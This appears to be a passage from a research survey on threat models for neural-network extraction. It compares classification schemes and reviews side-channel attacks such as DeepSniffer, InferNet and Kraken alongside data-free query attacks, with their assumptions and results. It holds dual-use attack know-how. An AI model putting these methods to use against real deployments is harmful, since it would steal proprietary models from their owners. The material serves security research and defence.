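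| Family | i5-3470 | i7-3770K | i7-4770 | i7-6850K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| DenseNet | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| MobileNet | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.83 |
| ResNet | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| VGG | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.316 | 0.495 | 0.661 | 0.836 |

Random guessing among five families would average 0.2, so on the i5-3470 the attack was only a little better than chance. The number of ResNet50's convolutions that the adversary's program manages to count varies between machines, even though the network is the same.

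Hackett and colleagues suggest that cache policies and slower responses to Flush+Reload explain the weak results on older processors. They rule out cache size because Hong and colleagues succeeded with a smaller cache. Age does not fully explain the results either, because the i5-3470 and i7-3770K belong to the same generation. The experiment used only one machine for each processor, so it cannot separate the processor's effect from that of other differences between the machines.

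A DeepRecon adversary also has to know which version of TensorFlow the victim runs. When Hackett and colleagues moved from TensorFlow 1.10 to 2.10, the signal for matrix multiplication stopped working, and accuracy generally fell on three of the four processors.

### Knowledge, access and preparation

Hackett and colleagues justify the S_p label for DeepRecon with three assumptions: the adversary can run a program on the target's machine, that program and the target's use the same framework files, and the adversary knows the type of CPU. Only the last is clearly about what the adversary knows. Running a program on the machine is a form of access, and the shared files are a condition of the system that makes this access useful.

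To identify a network from its counts, the adversary also needs counts from known networks for comparison. DeepSniffer needs the kernel records of thousands of networks. The PINCH scheme does not record this preparation. Its auxiliary-data question covers the target's dataset, so both attacks receive D_n (no data), even though both need a large collection of measurements.

An adversary may know the target's hardware, be able to run code on it, or have recordings from other devices, and can have any one of these without the others. A former employee may know which server a company uses but be unable to run anything on it. A cloud customer may share a machine with the target but have no recordings from a similar machine. A security laboratory may have recordings from hundreds of devices but not from the target's.

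Other classifications make some of these distinctions. Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, separate the access an attack requires from what they call the profiling phase. In this phase the adversary has an exact copy of the system, knows how it implements the network, and controls its inputs. The adversary records the copy's behavior and later compares the target's signals with those records. Potluri and Koushanfar (2024), in *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, list the adversary's knowledge of the model separately from resources such as probes, oscilloscopes and access to a chip's test port. Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, sort attacks by physical or remote access. They leave out the profiling phase because they consider it part of more general classifications,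 but DeepSniffer's results under TensorFlow are a good reason to include it.

### When preparation replaces knowledge

In *InferNet* (Anwar, O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, 2026), the adversary has an executable file containing the target model and runs it on a machine with a GPU. The adversary has no administrator rights but is allowed to use the profiler nvprof, which reports totals for each kernel, such as the number of calls and the time spent, but not the order of the calls. A classifier compares these totals with profiles of known architectures and picks the closest match.

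Anwar and colleagues profiled 90 architectures on two GPUs and in both frameworks. They then varied how closely the adversary's reference profiles matched the target's environment. The table shows the share of architectures that two of their classifiers identified exactly.

| Reference profiles | Target | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same GPU and framework | Same | 100% | 100% |
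| Quadro RTX 8000 | Tesla T4 | 42.5% | 71.4% |
| Tesla T4 | Quadro RTX 8000 | 45.3% | 74.6% |
| PyTorch | TensorFlow | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| TensorFlow | PyTorch | 41.1% | 64.1% |
| Both frameworks | Either | 100% | 100% |

The first and last rows have the same scores, but the adversary in the last row uses a broader set of reference profiles and so doesn't need to know the target's framework. Most of the classifiers needed only one profile for each candidate, which reduced the preparation time from more than 20 hours to under 30 minutes.

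The adversary may also learn about the environment during the attack. Anwar and colleagues found that PyTorch and TensorFlow use largely different kernels, so a profile that lists kernel names would probably reveal the framework. An ordinary program can usually find out from the operating system which CPU it is running on, so it is seldom realistic to assume that an adversary who already has a program on the target's machine doesn't know the CPU.

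The results cover only two GPUs from the same Nvidia generation, and Anwar and colleagues did not test whether using profiles from both would remove the loss in accuracy between them. Read alone, the Naive Bayes results in the mismatched rows overstate the adversary's likely success, because a real adversary would have to choose a classifier before knowing which one transfers well. InferNet also chooses from a list of architectures and cannot reconstruct one that is missing from it. But it did identify models whose final layer had changed, and random forest and Naive Bayes still identified every architecture after pruning had reduced the models to 50% of their capacity.

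Access to profiling is the harder condition to meet. Newer versions of Nvidia's profiling tools can restrict profiling to administrators, but cloud providers apply the restriction unevenly, and older versions may still run. Anwar and colleagues do not claim that every provider allows this access.

### What attacks on weights assume

Recovering weights takes far more detailed knowledge of the environment than recovering layers. The usual method is correlation power analysis. A processor computes a neuron's output by adding products one at a time, so that after each step the running sum *z* is

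$$z_{i+1} = w_i x_i + z_i$$

where *w*ᵢ is an unknown weight and *x*ᵢ a known input. The adversary tries every plausible value of *w*ᵢ, calculates how many bits of the stored sum would change, and keeps the value whose predictions best match the measured power or radiation over many inputs. For example, if the running sum is 4 and the input is 3, a weight of 1 changes the sum to 7 and flips two bits. A weight of 2 changes it to 10 and flips three.

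These predictions are wrong if the chip adds the products in a different order or stores the sum in a different format. The problem is worse on GPUs, which compute many sums at once. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) studied how Nvidia's Tensor Cores, the units that multiply matrices, divide the work among groups of 32 threads. BarraCUDA, an attack from 2025, had modelled the energy use of a single thread on the GPU's general-purpose cores. Modelling the whole group, which required better knowledge of the hardware, reduced the number of measurements the attack needed.

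Kraken also assumes generous access. The target is a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer whose chip has no metal cover, and the adversary holds an electromagnetic probe directly above the GPU. Horvath and colleagues photographed the chip in infrared to find the right area, then tested positions for leakage by comparing measurements taken with fixed weights to measurements taken with random weights. To repeat that last step, an adversary would need a second device that they could load with their own weights. The network was small, with two convolutional layers of 32 filters each, and the adversary knew its inputs. According to Qaiss and colleagues, the attack also assumes that the adversary knows the weights of earlier layers.

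In a separate exploratory test, Horvath and colleagues detected leakage from an RTX 4090 graphics card running a language model, measured through glass from 100 cm away. If this develops into a practical attack, the adversary will no longer have to touch the device but will still need to know how it performs its computations.

Qaiss and colleagues simulated an adversary that had complete knowledge of the device and noise-free measurements, but it still could not copy the deepest of their networks. The weights of deep networks therefore have some protection besides the secrecy of the hardware details.

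### Writing the environment down

A threat model can keep the S label for comparison with other work and add three lines below it for knowledge, access and preparation. The descriptions of the attacks in this section would then read as follows.

| Attack | Knowledge | Access | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSniffer | Framework and type of GPU | Probe on two connections; a profiler in the experiments | Kernel records of thousands of networks from a similar system |
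| DeepRecon | Intel CPU; framework and version | Ordinary program on the same machine, sharing the framework's files | Operation counts of known networks |
| InferNet | None about the framework if the references cover both | The model as an executable; permission to profile the GPU | At least one profile of each candidate |
| Kraken | How the GPU schedules and stores its calculations | Probe above the bare chip; known inputs | Map of the chip; leakage tests on a device the adversary controls |

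The knowledge line should specify any versions the attack depends on and whether the adversary has the information at the start or obtains it during the attack. The S label then describes what the adversary knows at the start. For access, the important details are the adversary's permissions, any equipment, and whether they must open the device. The preparation line should name the reference device and how it differs from the target, because the same attack can score 100% when the GPUs match and 45% when they differ.

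The three lines also help an owner see what a defence would change. Concealing the make of the GPU removes knowledge, but an adversary with profiles from several GPUs may not need it. Restricting the profiler removes the access that InferNet needs but does not affect DeepRecon. Hong and colleagues tested a defence that corrupts the signal by running a tiny second network alongside the target. It raised DeepRecon's errors on ResNet50 from about 3 to at least 1,280 and increased the time for a prediction from 18 seconds to about 24.

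The manufacturer of a product on general sale should assume that the adversary is well prepared. Anyone who buys one smart camera can buy another of the same model, open it and record measurements from it for months. The manufacturer determines whether they can also load their own networks onto it, and for attacks that learn from known examples, this may matter more than whether the chip's name is secret. A cloud provider's customers may be able to rent the same type of machine and run any network on it, which would let them prepare thoroughly before they share hardware with the target.

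## Deciding what auxiliary data the adversary has

The last question is about the target's dataset, such as the photographs its owner used for training. Hackett and colleagues describe an adversary with partial data (D_p) as someone who knows something about this dataset and can therefore obtain part of it, perhaps because the owner has published some of it or an earlier attack exposed it.

An adversary with no information about the dataset (D_n) may still have many images. Hackett and colleagues assume that anyone can download the open datasets in deep learning libraries and online repositories. Someone who sends ImageNet photographs to a medical classifier, knowing nothing about its training data, is therefore a D_n adversary. DeepSniffer and DeepRecon are D_n attacks because the target performs the same operations on any image, so the adversary doesn't need a relevant one.

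D_p is harder to apply. Hackett and colleagues assign it to KnockoffNets because their adversary uses knowledge of the target's architecture and training data to choose queries. The adversary in the original KnockoffNets paper has no such knowledge and sends ImageNet pictures, which fits D_n. Hackett and colleagues also assign D_p to their inversion attack, partly because the adversary knows roughly what the model recognises, such as faces. Liu and colleagues list the same attack as needing no auxiliary data, since it can start from random noise. If knowing that a model recognises faces were enough for D_p, almost every API customer would qualify.

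The scheme also has no label for an adversary who holds the whole dataset, and D_p is the closest match. A company is in this position if it uploads its own data to a cloud service and gets back only predictions.

### Three ways to sort the same images

Between partial data and none, ML-Doctor has the shadow dataset, which PINCH dropped. An adversary might build one by collecting new examples from the same source as the training data, synthesising them, or adding noise to real ones. Oliynyk and colleagues ignore whether the target has seen the images and sort them by their resemblance to the training data:

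- **Original data** come from the same distribution as the training data.
- **Problem-domain data** belong to the same context but have a different distribution.
- **Non-problem-domain data** fit neither the context nor the distribution.
- **Data-free** attacks use no real data to train the copy.

Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia classifier on 20,000 of its chest X-rays and sells access to the model. The three schemes would sort an adversary's images as follows.

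| What the adversary holds | PINCH | ML-Doctor | Four data classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 of the training X-rays | D_p | Partial | Original |
| 2,000 other X-rays from the same hospital and years | Unclear | Shadow | Original |
| Public chest X-rays from another country | D_n | No exact place | Problem-domain |
| ImageNet photographs | D_n | None | Non-problem-domain |
| Images from a generator only | D_n | None | Data-free |

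PINCH does not clearly classify the second row, where the adversary holds no part of the target's dataset but knows where it came from. ML-Doctor does not cover the third row, because another country's patients and X-ray machines give a different distribution. This gap matters in practice because anyone who reads the product's description knows to look for chest X-rays, and Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that problem-domain data may be the most practical scenario for image classifiers. Researchers have also studied problem-domain data less than any other kind of real data.

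None of the schemes records how many images the adversary has or whether they come with correct labels.

### Disputed cases

Oliynyk and colleagues found several ambiguities when they sorted their 47 papers, and they present their solutions only as suggestions. One ambiguity is how to classify unused parts of a dataset. Researchers often split a standard dataset in half, train the target on one half and give the other to the adversary. Oliynyk and colleagues call the second half original data, while Liu and colleagues would call it a shadow dataset. Under PINCH, the classification depends on whether "the target's dataset" means the whole collection or only the images used for training. A random split also gives the adversary an advantage, because the two halves match more closely than X-rays taken a year apart at the same hospital, where the patients and perhaps the machine would have changed.

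Supposedly unrelated images may also include some of the target's own classes. Some researchers remove the shared classes, while others keep them and report the overlap. Oliynyk and colleagues classed all these collections as non-problem-domain because more than half of the images in each were unrelated, but a minority of related images can affect the attack's success. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) attacked a classifier of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) with images from several other sources. For adversaries with little of the training data, images from CIFAR-100, which has some similar classes, produced a successful copy, but random noise and photographs of house numbers did not.

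Oliynyk and colleagues call an attack data-free if the copy trains on no real images, even if the generator that produced its training images was itself trained on real ones. They concede that an adversary needs the same data whether it uses unrelated photographs to train a generator or sends them to the target. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) uses a stricter definition that also rules out public data.

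*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) describes an attack labelled data-free that pre-trains the copy on images from off-the-shelf generative models. Those models were themselves trained on real pictures, including pictures of animals and vehicles, the subjects of CIFAR-10. On that dataset the copy reached 84.22% accuracy with 10,000 queries and 87.8% with 200,000. Twenty times as many queries added less than four points, which suggests that the generative models had already supplied much of what the copy needed.

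Pre-trained weights can bring unreported data into an attack. A copy that starts from ImageNet weights has already learned from more than a million photographs, even if the adversary sends none of them to the target. The advantage grows when the pre-training data resemble the target's training data. In the hospital example, an adversary who downloads a network trained on public X-rays benefits from those X-rays without having any of them. Oliynyk and colleagues found that 29 of the 47 papers do not state which weights the copy started from. Of the 18 that do, nine trained the copy from scratch, seven used pre-trained weights and two tried both. The researchers therefore left pre-training out of their classification, but they recommend that future papers report it.

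### How data-free extraction works

A data-free adversary trains two networks during the attack. One is the copy. The other is a generator, which turns a list of random numbers into an image. The attack repeats four steps:

1. The generator produces a batch of images, which at first look like noise.
2. The adversary sends them to the target and records its outputs.
3. The adversary trains the copy to give the same outputs.
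4. The adversary adjusts the generator so that its next images cause more disagreement between the copy and the target.

The fourth step keeps the attack from wasting queries on images that the copy already handles correctly. It is also the most difficult. To adjust the generator, the adversary has to know how the disagreement *L* changes when an image *x* changes slightly, and calculating this exactly requires the target's parameters. The first data-free attacks estimated it as an adversary can estimate a gradient, by sending slightly altered images. For a change of size *ε* in some direction *u*, which is a pattern of changes to the pixels, the estimate is

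$$\text{slope of } L \text{ along } u \approx \frac{L(x+\varepsilon u)-L(x)}{\varepsilon}$$

Each estimate needs the target's output for the altered image and covers only one direction. Even a small 32 × 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values that could change.

Later attacks avoid these extra queries by training several copies at once. If two copies assign an image to different classes, at least one of them must disagree with the target, so the image is worth sending. The adversary can therefore adjust the generator by using the disagreement among the copies, whose parameters are available. Nguyen and colleagues measure it by the spread of the copies' probabilities. For *K* copies, where *w*ₖ is the probability that copy *k* gives to a class and *w̄* is the average, the spread is

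$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k-\bar w)^2}$$

For example, if two copies assign pneumonia probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the spread is 0.3. If both assign 0.9, the spread is zero and the image is of little use for training either copy. A second term in the calculation favours batches with equal numbers of every class, so that the generator does not keep producing the same class.

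### Why it takes so many queries

Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 50,000 queries, typically no more than one for each image in the target's training set. Data-free attacks usually needed millions, or at least 100 for each training image. Part of this difference comes from the experimental setup, because an adversary with real images stops querying when the collection runs out, while one with a generator can keep producing new images.

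Estimating slopes explains some of the remaining difference, but attacks that avoid it also need millions of queries. One such attack, by Nguyen and colleagues, used more than eight million on CIFAR-10. Real images have a more general advantage because they already lie in the small region of possible inputs where the owner cares about the target's predictions. A generator starts outside this region, so the copy spends much of its training on images that no customer would send. Each adjustment to the generator also changes the kind of image it produces, so the copy has to keep adapting and may forget what it learned earlier.

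The size of the relevant region is hard to estimate. Shafran and colleagues estimate that a random image has a 0.00001% chance of falling inside it for their CIFAR-10 model. They rescale the model's outputs to make it less confident, then count an image as inside if the model still classifies it with high confidence. Without the rescaling, the same test puts 59% of random images inside. The argument that random queries are wasteful is sound, but this estimate depends almost entirely on how they measure confidence.

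Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, describe a newer method called E³ that matches earlier generator-based attacks with about 0.5% of their queries. If an earlier attack needed 20 million queries, E³ would need 100,000. Its CIFAR-10 copy reached 94.01% accuracy, compared with 95.94% for the target. E³ uses language to guide its choice of images, which presumably requires a model already trained to relate words to pictures. If so, the reduction in queries comes partly from that model's training data, even though the attack is called data-free.

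A data-free adversary also can't tell when to stop. In the run by Nguyen and colleagues, the copy's accuracy was 51.43% after 7.4 million queries and 74.10% after 8.8 million, and it fluctuated in between. The researchers measured this using the target's test images. An adversary without test images would not know which version of the copy to keep. Nguyen and colleagues' own method, MetaDFME, reduces the fluctuations by training the generator to change its images less from one round to the next. If researchers use the target's test set to pick the best version, they have given the adversary data, even if they describe the threat model as data-free.

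### Training images and shadow images

ML-Doctor compares partial and shadow data most directly. Liu and colleagues divided each of four image datasets into quarters and trained the target on one quarter. The partial-data adversary received 70% of that quarter, and the shadow-data adversary received a different quarter. Each adversary sent its images to the target and trained a copy with the target's architecture on the returned probabilities. The table shows how often the copy agreed with the target on test images. The last two columns are for targets trained with DP-SGD, which limits each example's influence and adds random noise.

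| Target's task | Shadow | Partial | Shadow, DP-SGD | Partial, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face attributes (CelebA) | 80.3% | 75.4% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 93.2% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| Animals and vehicles (STL10) | 66.3% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Race from faces (UTKFace) | 90.7% | 85.1% | 84.5% | 83.8% |

Real training images were less useful than shadow images in every ordinary test, by 2.6 to 13.8 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the target returns very confident probabilities for images it has trained on, which contain less information. Their targets had indeed reached 100% accuracy on the training images. A simpler explanation is that the shadow-data adversary had about 43% more images.

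The DP-SGD results favour the first explanation, because the gap almost disappeared even though the difference in the number of images was the same. With DP-SGD, attacks to detect whether an image was in the training set did little or no better than chance, so these targets' outputs on training images were much like their outputs on other images. The comparison is imperfect because DP-SGD also changes how hard a target is to copy.

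Liu and colleagues also found that models that had memorised more of their training data were harder to steal. They attribute this to the adversary's lack of the exact training data. That cannot be the whole reason, because their partial-data adversary, with 70% of the training data, did worse than the adversary with none.

### When the target only supplies labels

Shafran and colleagues asked whether an adversary who already has the right data gains anything from the target. They gave the adversary a random share of the CIFAR-10 training images, without labels. The copy reached 79.21% accuracy with 10% of the images and 92.09% with 50%, against 95.54% for the target. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the copy reached 77.85% with 10% of the data, against 83.64% for the target.

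Shafran and colleagues then trained the same networks on the same data with the correct labels, without querying the target. The results were nearly identical to those of an adversary who received labels from the target. Full probabilities raised accuracy by about four points when the adversary had little data, but this advantage disappeared as the data increased. Sending the target extra images from elsewhere added at most 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 for an adversary who had half of the training set. They conclude that the target is just a "labeling oracle" that supplies labels the adversary could buy elsewhere.

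They estimate that human labels for all 60,000 images in CIFAR-10 would cost about $2,400. A data-free attack with 20 million queries is cheaper than labeling only if each query costs less than $0.00012. Orekondy and colleagues paid roughly ten times that per query when they tested KnockoffNets. An adversary with 5% of the data needs only 3,000 queries and could pay up to $0.80 for each before labeling became cheaper.

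This calculation assumes that collecting the images is free, which is reasonable for pictures of cats and trucks. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that acquiring medical data costs much more. Suppose each X-ray in the hospital example costs $10 to obtain and $5 for a radiologist to label. A competitor who collects and labels 20,000 X-rays pays $300,000. One who obtains the same X-rays but takes the labels from the hospital's model saves at most $100,000. An adversary avoids the $200,000 cost of the X-rays only if the attack works with cheaper images.

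The argument also applies only to theft. Shafran and colleagues measure accuracy and exclude attacks that aim for fidelity. An adversary who wants to find the target's mistakes can't learn them from correct labels, even if those labels are cheap.

### Copying a medical classifier with the wrong images

Wang and Luan tested an adversary who has only mismatched images. Their target classifies microscope images of diseased and healthy tissue (PathMNIST). The adversary queried it with everyday photographs from TinyImageNet and images of kidney cells from TissueMNIST. The paper's text gives the copy's accuracy as 37.06% when the target returned probabilities and 40.15% when it returned labels, but the table gives 34.69% and 36.32%. A later stage of the study starts from a model with 36.32% accuracy, so the table is probably right, at least for labels.

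The target itself scored 85.72%, so the copy kept less than half of its accuracy. An earlier stage of the study had deliberately corrupted the target's training data. Random guessing among PathMNIST's nine classes would score about 11%. Wang and Luan describe the result as recovering meaningful behaviour, which is fair, but the copy is too inaccurate to sell as a substitute for the original. The experiment does not separate the contribution of the kidney cells, which are arguably problem-domain data, from that of the photographs. Labels also worked better than probabilities, which is odd because most other studies found the opposite.

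Mismatched images worked much better for Atli and colleagues, who used KnockoffNets to make a copy of a retina-scan classifier that kept about 83% of the target's accuracy. The two studies differ in their targets and images, and perhaps in pre-training, so they do not show how well such an attack would work on chest X-rays.

Shafran and colleagues propose an explanation for why unrelated images help at all. Suppose a target separates two classes with the straight line *y* = *αx*, and customers only send it inputs with *x* between 20 and 80. If the line continues unchanged outside this range, an adversary can find *α* from points anywhere. If it bends twice outside the range, an adversary who doesn't know which part matters has to find five numbers. To test this on real models, they made the targets return plausible but false predictions when their confidence was low. Unrelated images then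 became less useful, and the adversary's results depended more on having data from the right distribution.

### What the measurements have in common

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Liu and colleagues compare two adversaries who both have original data, as Oliynyk and colleagues define it. They find that training images work no better than similar images, but their comparison doesn't measure how much either kind improves on unrelated images. Shafran and colleagues vary the amount of original data and find that it matters a great deal. Wang and Luan's adversary has no original data and produces a poor copy. These results are consistent with the view that the adversary's images should resemble the training data, and that it matters little whether the target was trained on them.

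The one real disagreement is over the actual training data. Shafran and colleagues describe it as one of the best query sets an adversary could have, but ML-Doctor's results contradict this for targets that have memorised their training images. The scores are also not comparable, because ML-Doctor's 90.7% is agreement with the target, whereas Shafran and colleagues' 92.09% and Wang and Luan's 40.15% are accuracy, on tasks of very different difficulty.

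### Recording the data

For extraction, it makes sense to classify shadow data as D_p and add the word "shadow". The adversary has used knowledge of the target's dataset to find similar images, and ML-Doctor's results give no reason to treat this adversary as weaker than one with real training images. Problem-domain images from public sources can stay under D_n as long as the threat model names them. Otherwise, D_n would not distinguish an adversary with 100,000 foreign X-rays from one with 100,000 pictures of dogs.

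The entry should also cover data that never reach the target, including whatever trained the generator and the copy's initial weights. If the adversary uses labelled images to choose the best copy, those belong in the entry as well. For the pneumonia classifier, three complete entries might read:

| Label | Images sent to the target | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| D_p, shadow | 2,000 unlabelled X-rays from the same hospital, none used in training | Copy pre-trained on ImageNet |
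| D_n, problem-domain | 100,000 public X-rays from another country | Copy pre-trained on the same X-rays; 500 labelled ones used to choose the final version |
| D_n, data-free | Images from a generator trained during the attack | None; copy trained from scratch, last version kept |

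## Combining the three answers into a threat model

The answers about model access, environment and data combine into one of eight triples. For example, (M_h, S_n, D_p) describes an adversary who can only send queries, knows nothing about the machine and holds part of the training data.

Published attacks fit five of the eight threat models. Familiar attacks such as KnockoffNets and DeepSniffer fit three, and newer attacks fit the other two. *DeepSteal* (2021) describes an attack that reads some bits of a model's weights from a computer's memory, then trains a copy that matches those bits. In *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues calculated weights by combining queries with a chip's electromagnetic emissions. In *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (2023),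 the same researchers used emissions to recover scores that a device computes but does not return.

| Triple | What the adversary has | Published attack |
|---|---|---|
| (M_h, S_n, D_n) | Queries only | KnockoffNets in its original form; MetaDFME |
| (M_h, S_n, D_p) | Queries and part of the training data | KnockoffNets as PINCH describes it; the stealing attack in ML-Doctor |
| (M_h, S_p, D_n) | Queries and some knowledge of the machine | None found that uses this knowledge |
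| (M_h, S_p, D_p) | Queries, some knowledge of the machine and part of the training data | None found that uses the knowledge of the machine |
| (M_o, S_n, D_n) | A leak from an unknown machine | Closest fit: Coqueret and colleagues (2024) |
| (M_o, S_n, D_p) | A leak from an unknown machine and part of the training data | None found |
| (M_o, S_p, D_n) | A leak from a partly known machine | DeepSniffer; DeepRecon; Coqueret and colleagues (2023) |
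| (M_o, S_p, D_p) | A leak from a partly known machine and part of the training data | *DeepSteal* |

MetaDFME is the clearest case of the first triple, because Nguyen and colleagues explicitly rule out public data, knowledge of the architecture and any hardware or software access. Coqueret and colleagues' 2024 attack fits (M_o, S_n, D_n) less closely, because the adversary has no second device to practise on but does have physical access to the target. Someone holding a circuit board can often read the name of the chip, and even that counts as partial knowledge under PINCH's definition. This may be why so few examples combine a leak with an unknown machine.

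DeepSteal's data label comes from Coqueret and colleagues (2024), who list it among the attacks that use part of the training set or a test set. They add that it works only where the weights are in DRAM, a computer's main memory, so the adversary has to know something about the machine.

A complete threat model for the hospital's pneumonia classifier, including the details that a triple leaves out, might read: "Goal: a copy with at least 90% of the target's accuracy. Access: M_h, labels only, at most 2,000 queries, architecture unknown. Environment: S_n, not needed. Data: D_p, shadow, 2,000 unlabelled X-rays from the same hospital; copy pre-trained on ImageNet."

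### Which adversary is stronger

One adversary is at least as strong as another if it knows at least as much on every question. M_o counts as more knowledge than M_h, S_p as more than S_n, and D_p as more than D_n. Any attack that works for the weaker adversary also works for the stronger one, which can ignore its extra knowledge. For example, a competitor who has some of the hospital's X-rays can run MetaDFME without using them.

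This ranks some pairs of adversaries but not others. A former employee who remembers which server the hospital uses is (M_h, S_p, D_n), and a clinic that supplied some of the X-rays is (M_h, S_n, D_p). Each knows something the other does not, so neither is stronger.

On each question, the two adversaries in a ranked pair either both have the weaker answer, both have the stronger answer, or differ, with only the stronger adversary having the stronger answer. Three possibilities on each of three questions make 27 combinations. Eight of these compare a triple with itself, which leaves 19 ranked pairs. The eight triples form 28 pairs altogether, so the other nine have no ranking.

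Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) provide a formal basis for the order in a framework they call Model Privacy. They measure how well a defence protects a model by the error of the best attack available to the adversary. In simplified notation, this is

$$PL(\mathcal{A}) = \inf_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f,\hat f_a)\big]$$

where 𝒜 is the set of available attacks, ℱ the set of possible target models, *f̂*ₐ the copy that attack *a* produces and *ℓ* its distance from the target *f*. Each attack is judged by its worst expected error over the possible targets, and the adversary picks the attack with the lowest. Suppose a weaker adversary has two attacks, with errors of 0.30 and 0.20. A stronger adversary has both of these and a third. If the third has an error of 0.25, the best is still 0.20, and if it has an error of 0.05, the best falls to 0.05. Adding attacks can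 never raise the minimum.

The order therefore concerns the best possible attack, while experiments usually measure one particular attack. In ML-Doctor, the adversary with real training images did worse than the one with a shadow dataset. This does not contradict the order, because the two adversaries had different images and each had to use its own.

The order also depends on two conditions that the labels do not guarantee. The first is that an adversary with observed access can also send queries and read the outputs. DeepRecon needs only a program on the target's machine. An adversary who has such a program but no account with the service cannot run KnockoffNets, so this adversary is not stronger than an API customer. Writing "M_o, with queries and labels" or "M_o, leak only" specifies whether the adversary can also query the model.

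The second condition is that everything outside the triple is equal. An adversary with no data and ten million queries may well do better than one with some data and a hundred queries. Knowledge of the model's form can matter just as much. In the framework of Wang and colleagues, an adversary who knows that the target is a linear function of ten inputs can recover it exactly from ten queries. If the adversary knows only that similar inputs give similar outputs, the worst-case squared error falls in proportion to *n*^(−1/5), where *n* is the number of queries, so halving the error takes 32 times as many queries.

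### The two triples that PINCH tests

Hackett and colleagues focus on two of the eight triples, running KnockoffNets under (M_h, S_n, D_p) and both DeepSniffer and DeepRecon under (M_o, S_p, D_n). Neither adversary is stronger than the other. Because the two triples give opposite answers to all three questions, a difference between their results can't be traced to any single question.

Scores from attacks with different threat models are hard to compare. DeepSniffer's best result against DenseNet161, an image network, was 0.78, while KnockoffNets reached 0.29 on the ImageNet version. The difference could come from the leak, the data or the attacker's knowledge of the machine. It could also come from the measurements, since DeepSniffer's score rates the recovered sequence of layers and KnockoffNets' score is the share of predictions, among 1,000 classes, on which the copy matched the original.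 Oliynyk and colleagues left side-channel attacks out of their review of attacks on image classifiers, partly because they considered the adversaries' capabilities too different for a straightforward comparison.

Agreement between the two triples is also hard to interpret. Both KnockoffNets and DeepSniffer did badly against newer architectures such as ConvNeXt and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. DeepSniffer does not recognise some of their layers, while for KnockoffNets, Hackett and colleagues point to how many queries and how much training these networks require. The adversary they assume has to train a copy with the target's architecture, so a low score may reflect the difficulty of training that architecture. An adversary who chose a simpler network for the copy might do better.

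The label "partial" data can also be misleading. For CIFAR-100, the KnockoffNets adversary sent 50,000 images, the size of the whole training set, so the "partial" data appear to be all of the training images without their labels. Even so, the best copy agreed with its target on only 52% of test images.

Two more triples would be enough to separate the three questions. Starting from (M_h, S_n, D_p), a tester could change one answer at a time by removing the data to reach (M_h, S_n, D_n), adding a leak to reach (M_o, S_n, D_n), and then adding knowledge of the machine to reach (M_o, S_p, D_n). The tester would still need a measure of success that applies at every step, such as the fidelity of a finished copy.

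### Whether the other six triples matter

Hackett and colleagues say they omitted six triples "due to their indifference to extraction success", but they do not test this. Each omitted triple differs from a tested triple in exactly one answer, so the claim can be split into six smaller claims, one for each omitted triple.

| Omitted triple | Nearest tested triple | What changes | Does it affect extraction? |
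|---|---|---|---|
| (M_h, S_p, D_p) | (M_h, S_n, D_p) | Adds knowledge of the machine | Probably not |
| (M_o, S_n, D_n) | (M_o, S_p, D_n) | Removes knowledge of the machine | Yes, for DeepSniffer and DeepRecon |
| (M_h, S_n, D_n) | (M_h, S_n, D_p) | Removes the data | Yes, especially the number of queries |
| (M_o, S_p, D_p) | (M_o, S_p, D_n) | Adds data | Not for architecture; yes for some attacks on weights |
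| (M_h, S_p, D_n) | (M_o, S_p, D_n) | Removes the leak | Yes, because the side-channel attacks cannot run |
| (M_o, S_n, D_p) | (M_h, S_n, D_p) | Adds a leak | Probably, if the leak reveals more than the outputs |

The claim is most plausible for a pure API attack, where the adversary learns nothing from the hardware. Hackett and colleagues ran KnockoffNets on only one type of GPU and one type of CPU, relying on earlier reports that the hardware makes no difference. There may be small exceptions, because some attacks calculate weights from the target's scores and need those scores to many digits, which depends partly on the server's number format. But the adversary can usually see how precise the scores are without knowing anything about the server.

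For side-channel attacks, PINCH's own experiments contradict the claim. DeepSniffer failed completely when the target ran in TensorFlow, and Hackett and colleagues concluded that the threat model needed to include knowledge of the framework. Removing that knowledge therefore matters, because it can decide whether the attack works.

The claim is also doubtful for auxiliary data, because published attacks do fall into (M_h, S_n, D_n). Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 47 papers, and their table has 53 entries because some papers test several kinds of data. In 17 entries, the adversary's data come from the same distribution as the target's training data. Most of the other 36 would count as D_n, and 15 of those are data-free. PINCH therefore leaves out the larger share of published attacks on image classifiers through an API.

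The number of queries needed to make up for having no data varies widely. Many data-free attacks use millions, while KnockoffNets in PINCH used at most 80,000. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025), in *Attackers Can Do Better*, studied the effect of data more systematically. They attacked three CIFAR-10 classifiers that returned only labels, using the original images, a related dataset called CINIC-10, and images produced by Stable Diffusion, a pre-trained image generator. They used the same query budgets, from 1,000 to 45,000, for every source.

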